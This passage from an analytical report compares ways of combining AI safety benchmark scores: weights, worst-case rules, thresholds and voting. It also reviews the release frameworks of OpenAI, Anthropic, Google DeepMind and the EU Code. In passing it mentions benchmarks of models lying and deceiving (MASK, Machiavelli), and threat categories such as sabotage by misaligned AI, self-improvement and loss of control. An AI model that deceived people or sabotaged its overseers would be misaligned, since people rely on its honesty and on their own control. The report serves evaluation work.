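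On the CAIS table, Opus 4.7 wins at least 85% of such draws. It beats GPT-5.5 in about 91% of them, while Grok 4.3 beats GLM 5.1 in only about 76%, even though both leads are 7.5 points under equal weights. GLM outscores Grok by 32.5 points on MASK, so weightings that favor MASK can put GLM ahead, whereas GPT-5.5's largest advantage over Opus is 7.2 points. The gap between two composite scores is therefore a poor guide to how likely their order is to hold when the weights change.

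The 91% is a share of weightings, not the probability that Opus is safer than GPT-5.5. Many of those weightings are ones nobody would defend, since with six tests the largest weight in a random draw averages 41%. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different languages, uses a milder method, multiplying each of its default weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If the evaluator starts from equal weights and stays within that range, Opus 4.7 comes first on the CAIS table under every weighting, though GLM can still pass Grok.

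An evaluator can also vary the weights so little that almost any ranking would hold. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores governments on how prepared they are for sentient AI, quotes Andrea Saltelli's warning that composites without rigorous sensitivity analysis can be "constructed to tell any story". Its top two and bottom two places held under every weighting tested, but the test moved two of the weights by only five percentage points.

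Two rankings can also agree closely overall but differ widely within one band of scores. When *ABAQUS* switched from its default weights to equal ones, the rank correlation over 4,559 languages was 0.959, where 1 means an identical order. Within the most sensitive band of scores, it was only 0.220. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide for a buyer choosing among a few leading models, who cares about the order within such a band.

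### The exact condition

Random draws are not needed to compare two models, because simple algebra gives the exact answer. Let $a$, $v$, $h$, $k$, $m$ and $t$ be the weights on the six tests in the order of the table's columns, from Agent Red Teaming to TextQuests. Subtracting Opus 4.7's score from GPT-5.5's on each test, and multiplying by the weights, gives the difference between their composites. Opus is safer exactly when

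$$41.7v + 13.8h + 3.6t > 3.0a + 7.2k + 4.0m$$

A percentage point of weight on virology affects the verdict as much as nearly six on MASK or fourteen on Agent Red Teaming. Opus does worst when all the weight outside virology goes to MASK. Even then, it stays ahead if $41.7v > 7.2(1-v)$, where $v$ is the weight on virology, which means a weight above 14.7%. Opus therefore ranks ahead whenever virology gets at least 15% of the weight, however the rest is divided among the other five tests.

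An evaluator would prefer GPT-5.5 only if they cared little about virology and more about lying and hijacking than about overconfidence. This could be a reasonable position. For example, a company that wants an office agent and already blocks biology questions with a separate filter might put 40% of the weight on Agent Red Teaming, 30% on MASK, 10% on each of the other three tests and nothing on virology. GPT-5.5 would then win by 2.0 points. If the company moved 5% of the weight to virology, taking it proportionally from the other tests, Opus would win again.

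Second place turns on a different judgement. GPT-5.5 is safer than Grok 4.3 exactly when

$$48.6a + 0.6h + 38.4k + 1.7m > 40.1v + 20.5t$$

Counting virology twice is enough to put Grok second, with 46.6 to GPT-5.5's 48.2. The Center for AI Safety may well believe that GPT-5.5's strengths outweigh its virology score, but equal weights don't show this, because they would produce the same order even if nobody had considered the question.

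The ranking of all seven models stays the same as long as the weights satisfy six such inequalities, one for each pair of models adjacent in the ranking. The same algebra can find every model that is best under some weighting, which is the starting point for Pareto filtering and portfolios.

### When the weights matter and when they don't

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran the largest study in this report of how weights affect AI safety scores. They tested 121 models on 46 tests in nine groups, such as privacy, jailbreak resistance and code security. They then took the 15 models with the highest unweighted averages and ranked them under six weighting profiles, each meant to reflect the priorities of one kind of user.

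| Profile | What it emphasises | First place | GPT-4o's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing (equal weights) | GPT-5 mini | 7 |
| Healthcare | Avoiding made-up facts, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Code assistant | Code security, resistance to attacks and jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, few needless refusals, coping with unusual input | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 |
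| Content moderator | Safety, jailbreak resistance, few needless refusals | GPT-5 mini | 12 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | 1 |

The paper's main text says that the top model changes across four of the six profiles. Its full results show four different winners, with GPT-5 mini first in three profiles. The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean tau between profiles was 0.455, so about 27% of pairs reversed on average.

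GPT-4o moved the most because its scores are uneven. It had the best privacy score, 91.1, but scored only 51.4 for jailbreak resistance. Some of the other changes matter less than they seem. Claude Haiku 4.5 led the healthcare profile by only 81.6 to 81.2, and a hospital would be unwise to choose a model on that basis. The paper also describes the profiles' weights only in words, so readers cannot judge whether the weights are extreme.

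The researchers drew 10,000 random weightings to check that their choice of profiles had not caused the result. Eight models ranked first in at least one draw, but the four with the best equal-weight averages took first place in 82% of draws. Across all the models, the mean Kendall's tau between the random-weight rankings and the equal-weight ranking was 0.775, which means that only about 11% of pairs of models switched order on average. Weights seem to matter much more for choosing among the best models than for telling good models from bad ones.

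In some tests the weights hardly matter. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothes shop. The test measures business ability rather than safety, but it also combines several metrics into one weighted score, with 70% of the weight on the shop's financial growth, 20% on reliable service and 10% on continuity, or attending to the shop throughout. When they tried two other weightings, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the middle of the ranking, changed places.

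Changing the weights, as long as they stay positive, can reverse only one of the 21 pairs among the seven models, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial growth and reliability rank every other pair in the same order, and all seven models have a perfect score for continuity. Gemini ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol only when growth has more than about 1.9 times the weight of reliability. The CAIS table also has seven models, but for 18 of its 21 pairs, some set of weights would reverse the order, although several of those reversals would take extreme weights.

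The two cases differ in whether the metrics agree. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a simpler example of agreement. GPT-5.4-mini came first in almost all of 2,000 random weightings of three metrics because it was the best of the four models on all three. When metrics agree, the verdict depends little on the weights, but the composite is also less necessary because any one of the metrics would give much the same ranking.

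Safety metrics often rank models differently. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores had little correlation with most other scores, and that models with better jailbreak resistance tended to refuse more harmless requests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that training aimed at one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, and that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs. If developers improve some metrics at the expense of others, the verdict will probably depend more on the weights as developers work harder on safety.

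### Comparison with measurement error

Changing how the tests are scored can also reorder the models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each reply was harmful. Zhang compared the judge's results under 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way.

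DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Across the six models, the average range was 13.4 percentage points. Much of this variation came from small changes in wording that left the judge's procedure and assigned role the same. Some wordings were consistently harsher, so the variation is not strictly noise, and testing more requests would not remove it. It is still a measurement problem, and having people label the disputed replies could help resolve it.

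The rankings changed much less than the rates. The mean tau between prompts was 0.89, so on average about 5% of model pairs, less than one of the 15, switched order. A harsher prompt raised most models' rates together, so their order mostly stayed the same. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often depended on the wording.

This 5% is not directly comparable with the 27% in *aiXamine*, because Zhang chose models with a wide range of safety levels, while the 27% comes from 15 leading models whose plain averages are within seven points of each other. Among all the models in *aiXamine*, random weights reversed about 11% of pairs. When Zhang varied the judge model as well as the prompt, the mean tau fell to 0.74, which corresponds to reversing about 13% of pairs. These figures come from different models and tests, but they give no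 reason to think that weights generally matter much more than measurement, or much less.

### The case for equal weights

Most composites use equal weights, which are easy to explain and prevent an evaluator from choosing weights to flatter a favoured model. Equal weights are also the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the relative importance of the metrics. If they regard every set of weights as equally likely, each of the $n$ weights has an expected value of $1/n$, so the expected value of a model's composite is the plain average of its scores.

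Few people know that little about the weights, since most would at least give virology more weight than overconfidence. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build indices of countries' performance, warns that equal weighting still assigns weights and can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for them.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the tests are grouped. *aiXamine* gives equal weight to its nine groups, so its single test of unusual input counts as much as its seven tests of made-up facts combined. If each test had equal weight, those seven would together count seven times as much as the single test. In the CAIS table, one could treat Agent Red Teaming and virology as a misuse group, MASK and Machiavelli as an honesty group, and each of the other two tests as its own group. Weighting those four groups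 equally would keep the models in the same order but cut GPT-5.5's lead over Grok 4.3 from 4.8 points to 1.1.

If two metrics measure the same thing, that thing gets double weight in the verdict. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four scores into a composite, but two of them have a correlation of 0.996. The paper acknowledges that the composite effectively counts the attack success rate twice.

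Correlated metrics may measure different things, so reducing their weights, the obvious remedy, can be a mistake. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but may reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, if one flaw makes a model both leak data and help fraudsters, the two scores will rise and fall together, but the leaks and the frauds will hurt different people, so both should count.

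Equal weights are a reasonable starting point. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* uses them to produce a reference ranking for comparison, "not a privileged truth". An evaluator who publishes only the equal-weight ranking makes the stronger claim that no plausible weights would change the part of the order that matters to readers, and should check that claim.

### Who should set the weights

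The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. It suggests that experts, citizens and politicians can help choose them. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, after which the task becomes too taxing. The six CAIS tests and the nine groups in *aiXamine* would be manageable, but *aiXamine*'s 46 separate tests would not.

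People asked to set weights by dividing up points will probably try to express how important each harm is, but a weighted sum uses their answers as exchange rates between scores. It would be better to ask how many points of extra overconfidence they would accept for a ten-point improvement on virology. Many people would find that hard to answer, which is a reason to be wary of the weights they give in answer to easier questions.

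The people who design a composite usually set its weights, but the Future of Life Institute leaves the weighting to its expert panel. On its grading sheet for risk assessment, panellists give each company one grade, and notes on how they weighted the indicators are optional. The final grades may therefore combine several unrecorded sets of weights.

Buyers have a good claim to set the weights for harms to themselves, but a much weaker one for harms to other people. A hospital knows better than a benchmark designer how much a privacy breach would harm it. A company that buys an office agent would suffer almost none of the harm from a pandemic, so it has little reason to give virology much weight. The weights for harms to others should probably come from a public body that answers to the people at risk. Experts can estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they have no special authority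 to decide how to compare a death with a loss of privacy. The OECD notes that participatory weighting works best when a national policy provides a clear basis for it, and that international comparisons often lack one. AI developers sell the same model in many countries, so they may face several incompatible sets of official weights.

People can sometimes agree on a ranking without agreeing on the weights. Suppose committee members want to give virology different weights, from 15% to 60% of the total, and split the rest equally among the other tests. They would all rank Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5, but they would disagree about whether GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 should come second, because that order reverses when virology's weight reaches about 26%.

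## Worst-case rules and minimum thresholds

A weighted sum lets good scores make up for bad ones, whatever the weights. An evaluator who objects to this can judge each model by its worst score, require a minimum standard on every metric, or rank the harms in strict order of priority. Leading AI companies have used some of these rules to decide which models to release.

### From the average to the worst score

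A worst-case rule ranks each model by its worst score alone. In the CAIS table, the worst score is 56.0 for Opus 4.7 (on Machiavelli), 84.0 for GPT-5.5 (on virology) and 90.1 for Grok 4.3 (on Agent Red Teaming). Opus therefore ranks safest, as it does by average score. The rest of the order is also the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large tie for last with 100. But the two rules can easily give different results. If GPT-5.5 had scored 95 on virology, its average would have been 44.1, still second, but a worst-case rule would have put it behind Grok.

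Between these two rules lies a family of averages called p-means. The p-mean of model $i$'s scores is

$$M_p(i) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, the p-mean is the plain average. Raising $p$ gives more influence to high scores, which are the bad ones when scores measure harm. At $p = 4$, an extra point on GPT-5.5's virology score of 84.0 raises the p-mean about 610 times as much as an extra point on its MASK score of 9.9.

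As $p$ goes to infinity, the p-mean approaches the worst score, $m$. The sum of the $p$th powers of the $n$ scores is at least $m^p$, because the worst score alone contributes that much, and at most $n m^p$, because no score is higher than $m$. The p-mean therefore lies between $m/n^{1/p}$ and $m$, and $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1 as $p$ grows. With six tests and $p = 10$, the p-mean is at most about 16% below the worst score.

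| Model | p = 1 (average) | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 10 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 70.3 | 84.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 90.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 70.6 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 86.4 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 74.1 | 79.6 | 87.2 | 100 |

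GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change places twice as $p$ increases. GLM has the better average and the better worst score, but Gemini has the lower p-mean when $p$ is between about 2.6 and 7.4. In that range the second-worst scores still matter a lot, and GLM's is 75.8 while Gemini's is 68.0. A compromise between two rules can therefore produce an order that neither rule produces. It is also hard to justify choosing 4 for $p$ over 2 or 10. The choice doesn't affect first place here, because Opus has the lowest p-mean for every $p$ of 1 or more. Where it does, an evaluator could use a portfolio, a small set of models that includes a good choice for every $p$.

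### The case for judging by the worst score

One of the two main premises behind a worst-case rule is that good results elsewhere cannot offset certain harms. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any useful model. A model that raised the chance of a pandemic by one in a trillion would be unacceptable even if it saved thousands of lives in hospitals, and no developer could show that its model did not carry such a small risk.

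It is more plausible to claim only that no realistic improvement in calibration would justify giving the public reliable help with a dangerous virus. But either a very heavy weight on virology or a threshold would give much the same result.

The weaker version also applies only to some harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely, one of which is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Overconfidence about exam questions would not meet that criterion, but a worst-case rule covering all six CAIS tests allows any one of them to decide a model's rank.

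The other premise is that an attacker picks the weakest point. Suppose an attacker can ask for the same dangerous information in English or in Welsh. Model R provides it 10% of the time in either language, while model S provides it 1% of the time in English and 19% in Welsh. Both models average 10%, but an attacker who knows to ask in Welsh will succeed almost twice as often with model S as with model R. An attacker who doesn't know this and picks a language at random has the same chance with both models on the first attempt, but may soon find out which language works better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports results for separate domains such as cyber, as well as across all domains.

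This premise holds only when the attacker can switch between routes to the same goal. Someone who wants help with a virus gains nothing from a model's tendency to deceive characters in a game. Opus 4.7's worst score is on Machiavelli, which, like TextQuests and the calibration test, doesn't involve an attacker. The premise seems to support a mixed rule that takes the worst score across the different ways of causing each harm, then adds those scores, weighted by the severity of the harm.

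### Ignored metrics, unlike scales and noise

A worst-case rule uses only each model's worst score and ignores the rest of the table. DeepSeek and Mistral tie at 100, although DeepSeek does better on both miscalibration (57.1 to Mistral's 80.5) and MASK (32.6 to 58.6), where lower scores are safer. If Mistral's virology score improved from 100 to 99, Mistral would rank as safer than DeepSeek. A developer whose model did very badly on one test would get no credit for improving on any other.

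One fix, called leximax, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. It puts DeepSeek ahead of Mistral, though only by 90.9 to 90.91. A one-point gain on virology would still reverse their order.

A worst-case rule also compares the levels of scores on unlike tests. It treats Opus's Machiavelli score of 56.0, for deception in games, as worse than its 44.5 for vulnerability to attacks on agents. An average assumes instead that a one-point difference means the same on every test, but where each scale starts doesn't affect the ranking. Adding 30 points to every model's Machiavelli score would leave the order of the averages unchanged. Under a worst-case rule, it would make GPT-5.5 the safest model, with 84.0 to Opus's 86.0. This is a weakness of the worst-case rule, because the general level of Machiavelli scores may depend largely on which games the designers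 picked.

Measurement error usually affects a worst score more than an average, and the noisiest test has the most influence. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time on each of six tests, five with 2,500 prompts and one with only 25. The small test will produce the worst score about 46% of the time, compared with about 17% if it were as large as the others.

When a verdict depends on a model's worst score, each added test is another chance for an unlucky result. If a model has a true failure rate of 10% on each of 20 tests, and each test has 100 prompts, its highest measured failure rate will average about 16%. A model that takes more tests can therefore look more dangerous than an equally safe model that takes fewer.

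### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the evaluator ranks the harms by importance, compares models on the first, and uses the next only to break a tie. If virology is ranked first, the order in the CAIS table is Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by DeepSeek and Mistral, which are tied until another metric is used. If Agent Red Teaming is ranked first, GPT-5.5 leads and Grok falls to fifth.

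Scores with a decimal place seldom tie, so the metric ranked first usually decides the whole verdict. Opus beats Grok by 1.6 points on virology, the first-ranked metric, so it wins overall regardless of how the two score on the other five tests. Few people who say that one harm matters most would want it to count for this much.

Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose lower scores are better and differences of less than 5 points count as ties. Models A, B and C score 40, 44 and 48 on virology, and 30, 20 and 10 on the next metric. A and B tie on virology, so B beats A on the next metric. C beats B the same way. But A beats C on virology, by 8 points. Sorting the virology scores into fixed bands, such as 40 to 45 and 45 to 50, would avoid the circle, but two models with almost the same score could fall into different bands.

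### Thresholds, cliffs and false failures

A minimum threshold is a standard that a model must meet on one metric, however well it does on the others. When scores measure harm, the threshold is a ceiling. Only Opus 4.7 would pass a ceiling of 60 on all six CAIS tests, and no model would pass a ceiling of 50, since all of them score at least 52.0 on Machiavelli. It makes more sense to set each test's ceiling according to what the score means and how serious the harm is.

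With a threshold, a tiny difference in score can change the verdict. A virology ceiling of 43 would pass Opus (42.3) and fail Grok (43.9). It would also treat Grok the same as Mistral (100), and give Anthropic no reason to improve on 42.3. Evaluators who disagree slightly about a model's replies could also reach opposite verdicts.

An abrupt change in the verdict at a threshold may be worth accepting, because a release decision has to change from yes to no somewhere. A company under commercial pressure will also find it harder to argue with a threshold that it set before testing. A threshold on the most serious harms need not replace the other metrics, since evaluators can still use an average to rank the models that pass.

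False failures are a more serious problem. If a safe model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 20 tests, its chance of passing them all is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so it fails at least one 64% of the time. Reducing that 64% to 5% would require each test to wrongly fail a safe model only about 0.26% of the time.

Test errors are probably not independent. If the same AI judge marks every test, its mistakes may cause a safe model to fail several tests at once, and fewer safe models will fail overall. If the errors always coincided, the chance of at least one false failure would be 5%, the same as for a single test.

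Retesting fails fewer safe models, but it also lets more dangerous ones through. If the evaluator repeats each failed test and counts only a second failure, a safe model's overall chance of failing drops from 64% to about 5%. But if a model is dangerous in one area and the relevant test detects this 90% of the time, its chance of escaping detection rises from 10% to 19%. That increase may be acceptable for minor harms such as rude jokes, but not for severe ones such as biological weapons.

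### OpenAI's scorecard and its replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained a worst-case rule. The company graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and recorded the grades on a scorecard. It did this in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all of those grades were high or lower. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities in different areas may improve at different rates, so it was safer to act when any one of them became dangerous than to wait for all of them.

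Because the categories had unlike scales, the scorecard defined each grade separately for each one. A high grade for CBRN meant, among other things, that the model could enable someone with basic training to create such a threat. A high grade for persuasion meant that the model could produce content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". People may doubt that these are equally dangerous, but the definitions let them see what is being compared. The rule was weaker on combinations of risks. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, yet a model with four medium grades could pass even if its hacking skills and autonomy were much more dangerous together.

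In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard. It dropped the low and medium grades, which it said had no operational role, and removed persuasion from the framework. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

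Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one category can still block a release, but only until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure, but objects that the safeguard sections generally don't specify how much assurance is required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026. That August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that some training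 continued because it met them. The company also promised to revise the framework.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The threshold seems to have had some effect. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability threshold was fairly specific, but the decision to release depended on a judgement about safeguards, and OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

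### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate analysis of each threat. The main ones are known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report that assesses the remaining risk from each threat, then the overall risk, and then whether the benefits justify the risks. A bad result on one threat does not automatically block a release, because Anthropic can decide that the benefits outweigh the risk. This is a form of compensation, but it trades risks against benefits rather than one metric against another.

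According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy was stricter, committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.

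Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, but Anthropic's own policy describes the change to its commitment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to a threshold on every category. It sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for CBRN threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. For some risks it also sets lower Tracked Capability Levels with proportionate precautions, so the precautions increase more gradually as capabilities grow.

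A model that reaches none of these levels counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. Good results in one domain cannot make up for unacceptable risk in another. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it aims for precautions that balance safety with innovation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

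### The EU Code and the power to override

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It leaves developers to set their own thresholds for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For each risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers are acceptable. The developer then judges each risk separately, with a safety margin, as well as the overall risk, and should proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. One unacceptable risk therefore blocks release, and judging the overall risk could reveal dangerous combinations that separate thresholds would miss.

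OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and other legal requirements. The document has tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It covers manipulation although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

| Framework | Does one failed category block release? | Who decides | Who may override |
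|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, if the grade after safeguards is above medium | CEO or a delegate | Board |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, until the company accepts the safeguards | CEO or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not automatically | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | None specified for ordinary decisions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, until the company accepts the remaining risk | An unspecified governance body | None specified |
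| EU Code | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | The developer | European Commission, using its powers under the AI Act |

In every case, the developer makes the initial decision about its own model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors with access to confidential information should verify companies' safety claims. An auditor could check whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards worked as the company claimed. These checks would be easier if companies stated in advance how effective the safeguards had to be.

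All three companies also let competitors' models affect their decisions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind may take into account that other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role.

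Comparing a model's risk with that of other available models makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can use an equally dangerous one. But if ten developers offer models that are equally likely to help with the same attack, each developer could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would hardly reduce the risk, even though the ten together make the attack much easier. A threshold based on each model's absolute risk could block all ten.

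## Voting rules with metrics as voters

Averages and worst-case rules both compare scores from different kinds of tests. Voting rules avoid this by combining only each metric's ranking of the models.

### What ranks keep and lose

Replacing scores with ranks removes the problem of units. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order on a test, such as taking logarithms, leaves their ranks unchanged, whereas the geometric mean only handles changes of unit. Ranks also work for metrics that have no real scale. Gordienko and colleagues, in *Beyond Arrow*, give the example of interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings. A panel might be able to rank models by interpretability without knowing how far apart they are.

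The evaluator still has to know whether a higher or lower score is safer on each test. If the CAIS virology scores were refusal rates, GPT-5.5 would beat Opus 4.7 on four of the six tests instead of three.

Ranks are also purely relative, so a voting rule can't support a pass mark or show whether models in general are getting safer.

The most serious loss is the size of the gaps within a single test. GPT-5.5 is much further behind Opus on virology than Grok 4.3 is, and seeing this doesn't require comparing virology with any other test. The lack of a common scale is a good reason not to add virology points to MASK points, but it isn't a reason to ignore gaps within one test.

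### Borda count and mean win rate

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, proposed his rule in 1781. The evaluator ranks the $m$ models on each metric and gives each model one point for every model ranked below it. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of model $i$ on metric $j$, with 1 the safest, its Borda count over $n$ metrics is

$$B_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (m - r_{ij})$$

The highest count wins, which is the same as the lowest sum of ranks. Models that tie share the average of the ranks they would have filled. On the CAIS table, the ranks are as follows:

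| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | HLE | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Sum of ranks | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 27 | 0.42 |
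| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 31.5 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Large | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 37.5 | 0.13 |

Mean win rate gives the same order by a slightly different route. For each metric, the evaluator works out the share of the other models that a model beats, and then averages those shares over the metrics. A model ranked $r$ out of $m$ beats $m - r$ of its $m - 1$ rivals, so without ties the mean win rate is

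$$W_i = \frac{B_i}{n(m-1)}$$

GPT-5.5 has 28 of a possible 36 Borda points, a mean win rate of 0.78. A tie in the table counts as half a win. Zhang and Hardt count only outright wins, while *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a win for both models. If there are many ties, the choice of convention could change the models' ranking.

Borda count puts GPT-5.5 first, whereas the average puts Opus first by 7.5 points. A test-by-test comparison of the two models explains the difference:

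| Test | Safer model | Lead in points | Lead in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Virology refusal | Opus 4.7 | 41.7 | 2 |
| HLE miscalibration | Opus 4.7 | 13.8 | 1 |
| MASK | GPT-5.5 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Machiavelli | GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| TextQuests harm | Opus 4.7 | 3.6 | 2 |

Borda count measures the gap between two models by how many other models score between them. Opus leads GPT-5.5 by a total of 59.1 points on the three tests where it scores higher, while GPT-5.5 leads by only 14.2 on the others. Counted in ranking places, however, GPT-5.5 leads seven to five. Its 4.0-point lead on Machiavelli counts as four places because three other models scored between the two. Opus's lead on virology is ten times as large but counts as only two places because only Grok scored in between.

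Summing ranks instead of averaging scores gives more influence to tests on which the scores are close together. Machiavelli accounts for 4% of the variation in the models' averages but 16% of the variation in their rank sums. If the models are about equally deceptive, their ranks on Machiavelli mostly reflect trivial differences.

Voting also makes the verdict sensitive to small changes in scores. If Opus had scored 54.5 on Machiavelli instead of 56.0, it would have moved ahead of DeepSeek and Gemini on that test and tied with GPT-5.5 overall. A score of 53.6 would have put it first overall, even though that 2.4-point improvement would have changed its average by only 0.4.

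### Pairwise majority

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the model that is safer on more metrics ranks higher. A model that beats every other model is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785.

On the CAIS table, GPT-5.5 and Opus each beat the other five models and tie with each other, with three test wins each. Grok, Gemini, GLM, DeepSeek and Mistral follow in that order, and each beats every model after it. Opus's 41.7-point lead on virology counts as one win, the same as GPT-5.5's 3.0-point lead on Agent Red Teaming.

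Gemini and GLM show the same effect. GLM has the better average because it is 38.0 points better on MASK and 1.1 points better on virology. Gemini still wins the vote 4–2 because it is slightly better on the other four tests, by a total of 20.1 points.

Pairwise majority uses less information than Borda count. It ignores how many places apart two models are on a test, and it treats a 4–2 win like a 6–0 win. But the order of two models never depends on which other models are in the table, which helps when a score is missing. Qwen3.6 Max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, but an evaluator can compare it with each rival on the five tests they share, without affecting any other pair. Qwen beats Mistral, ties with Gemini and loses to the other five. The tie doesn't fit into a single ranking, because Gemini beats DeepSeek, which beats Qwen.

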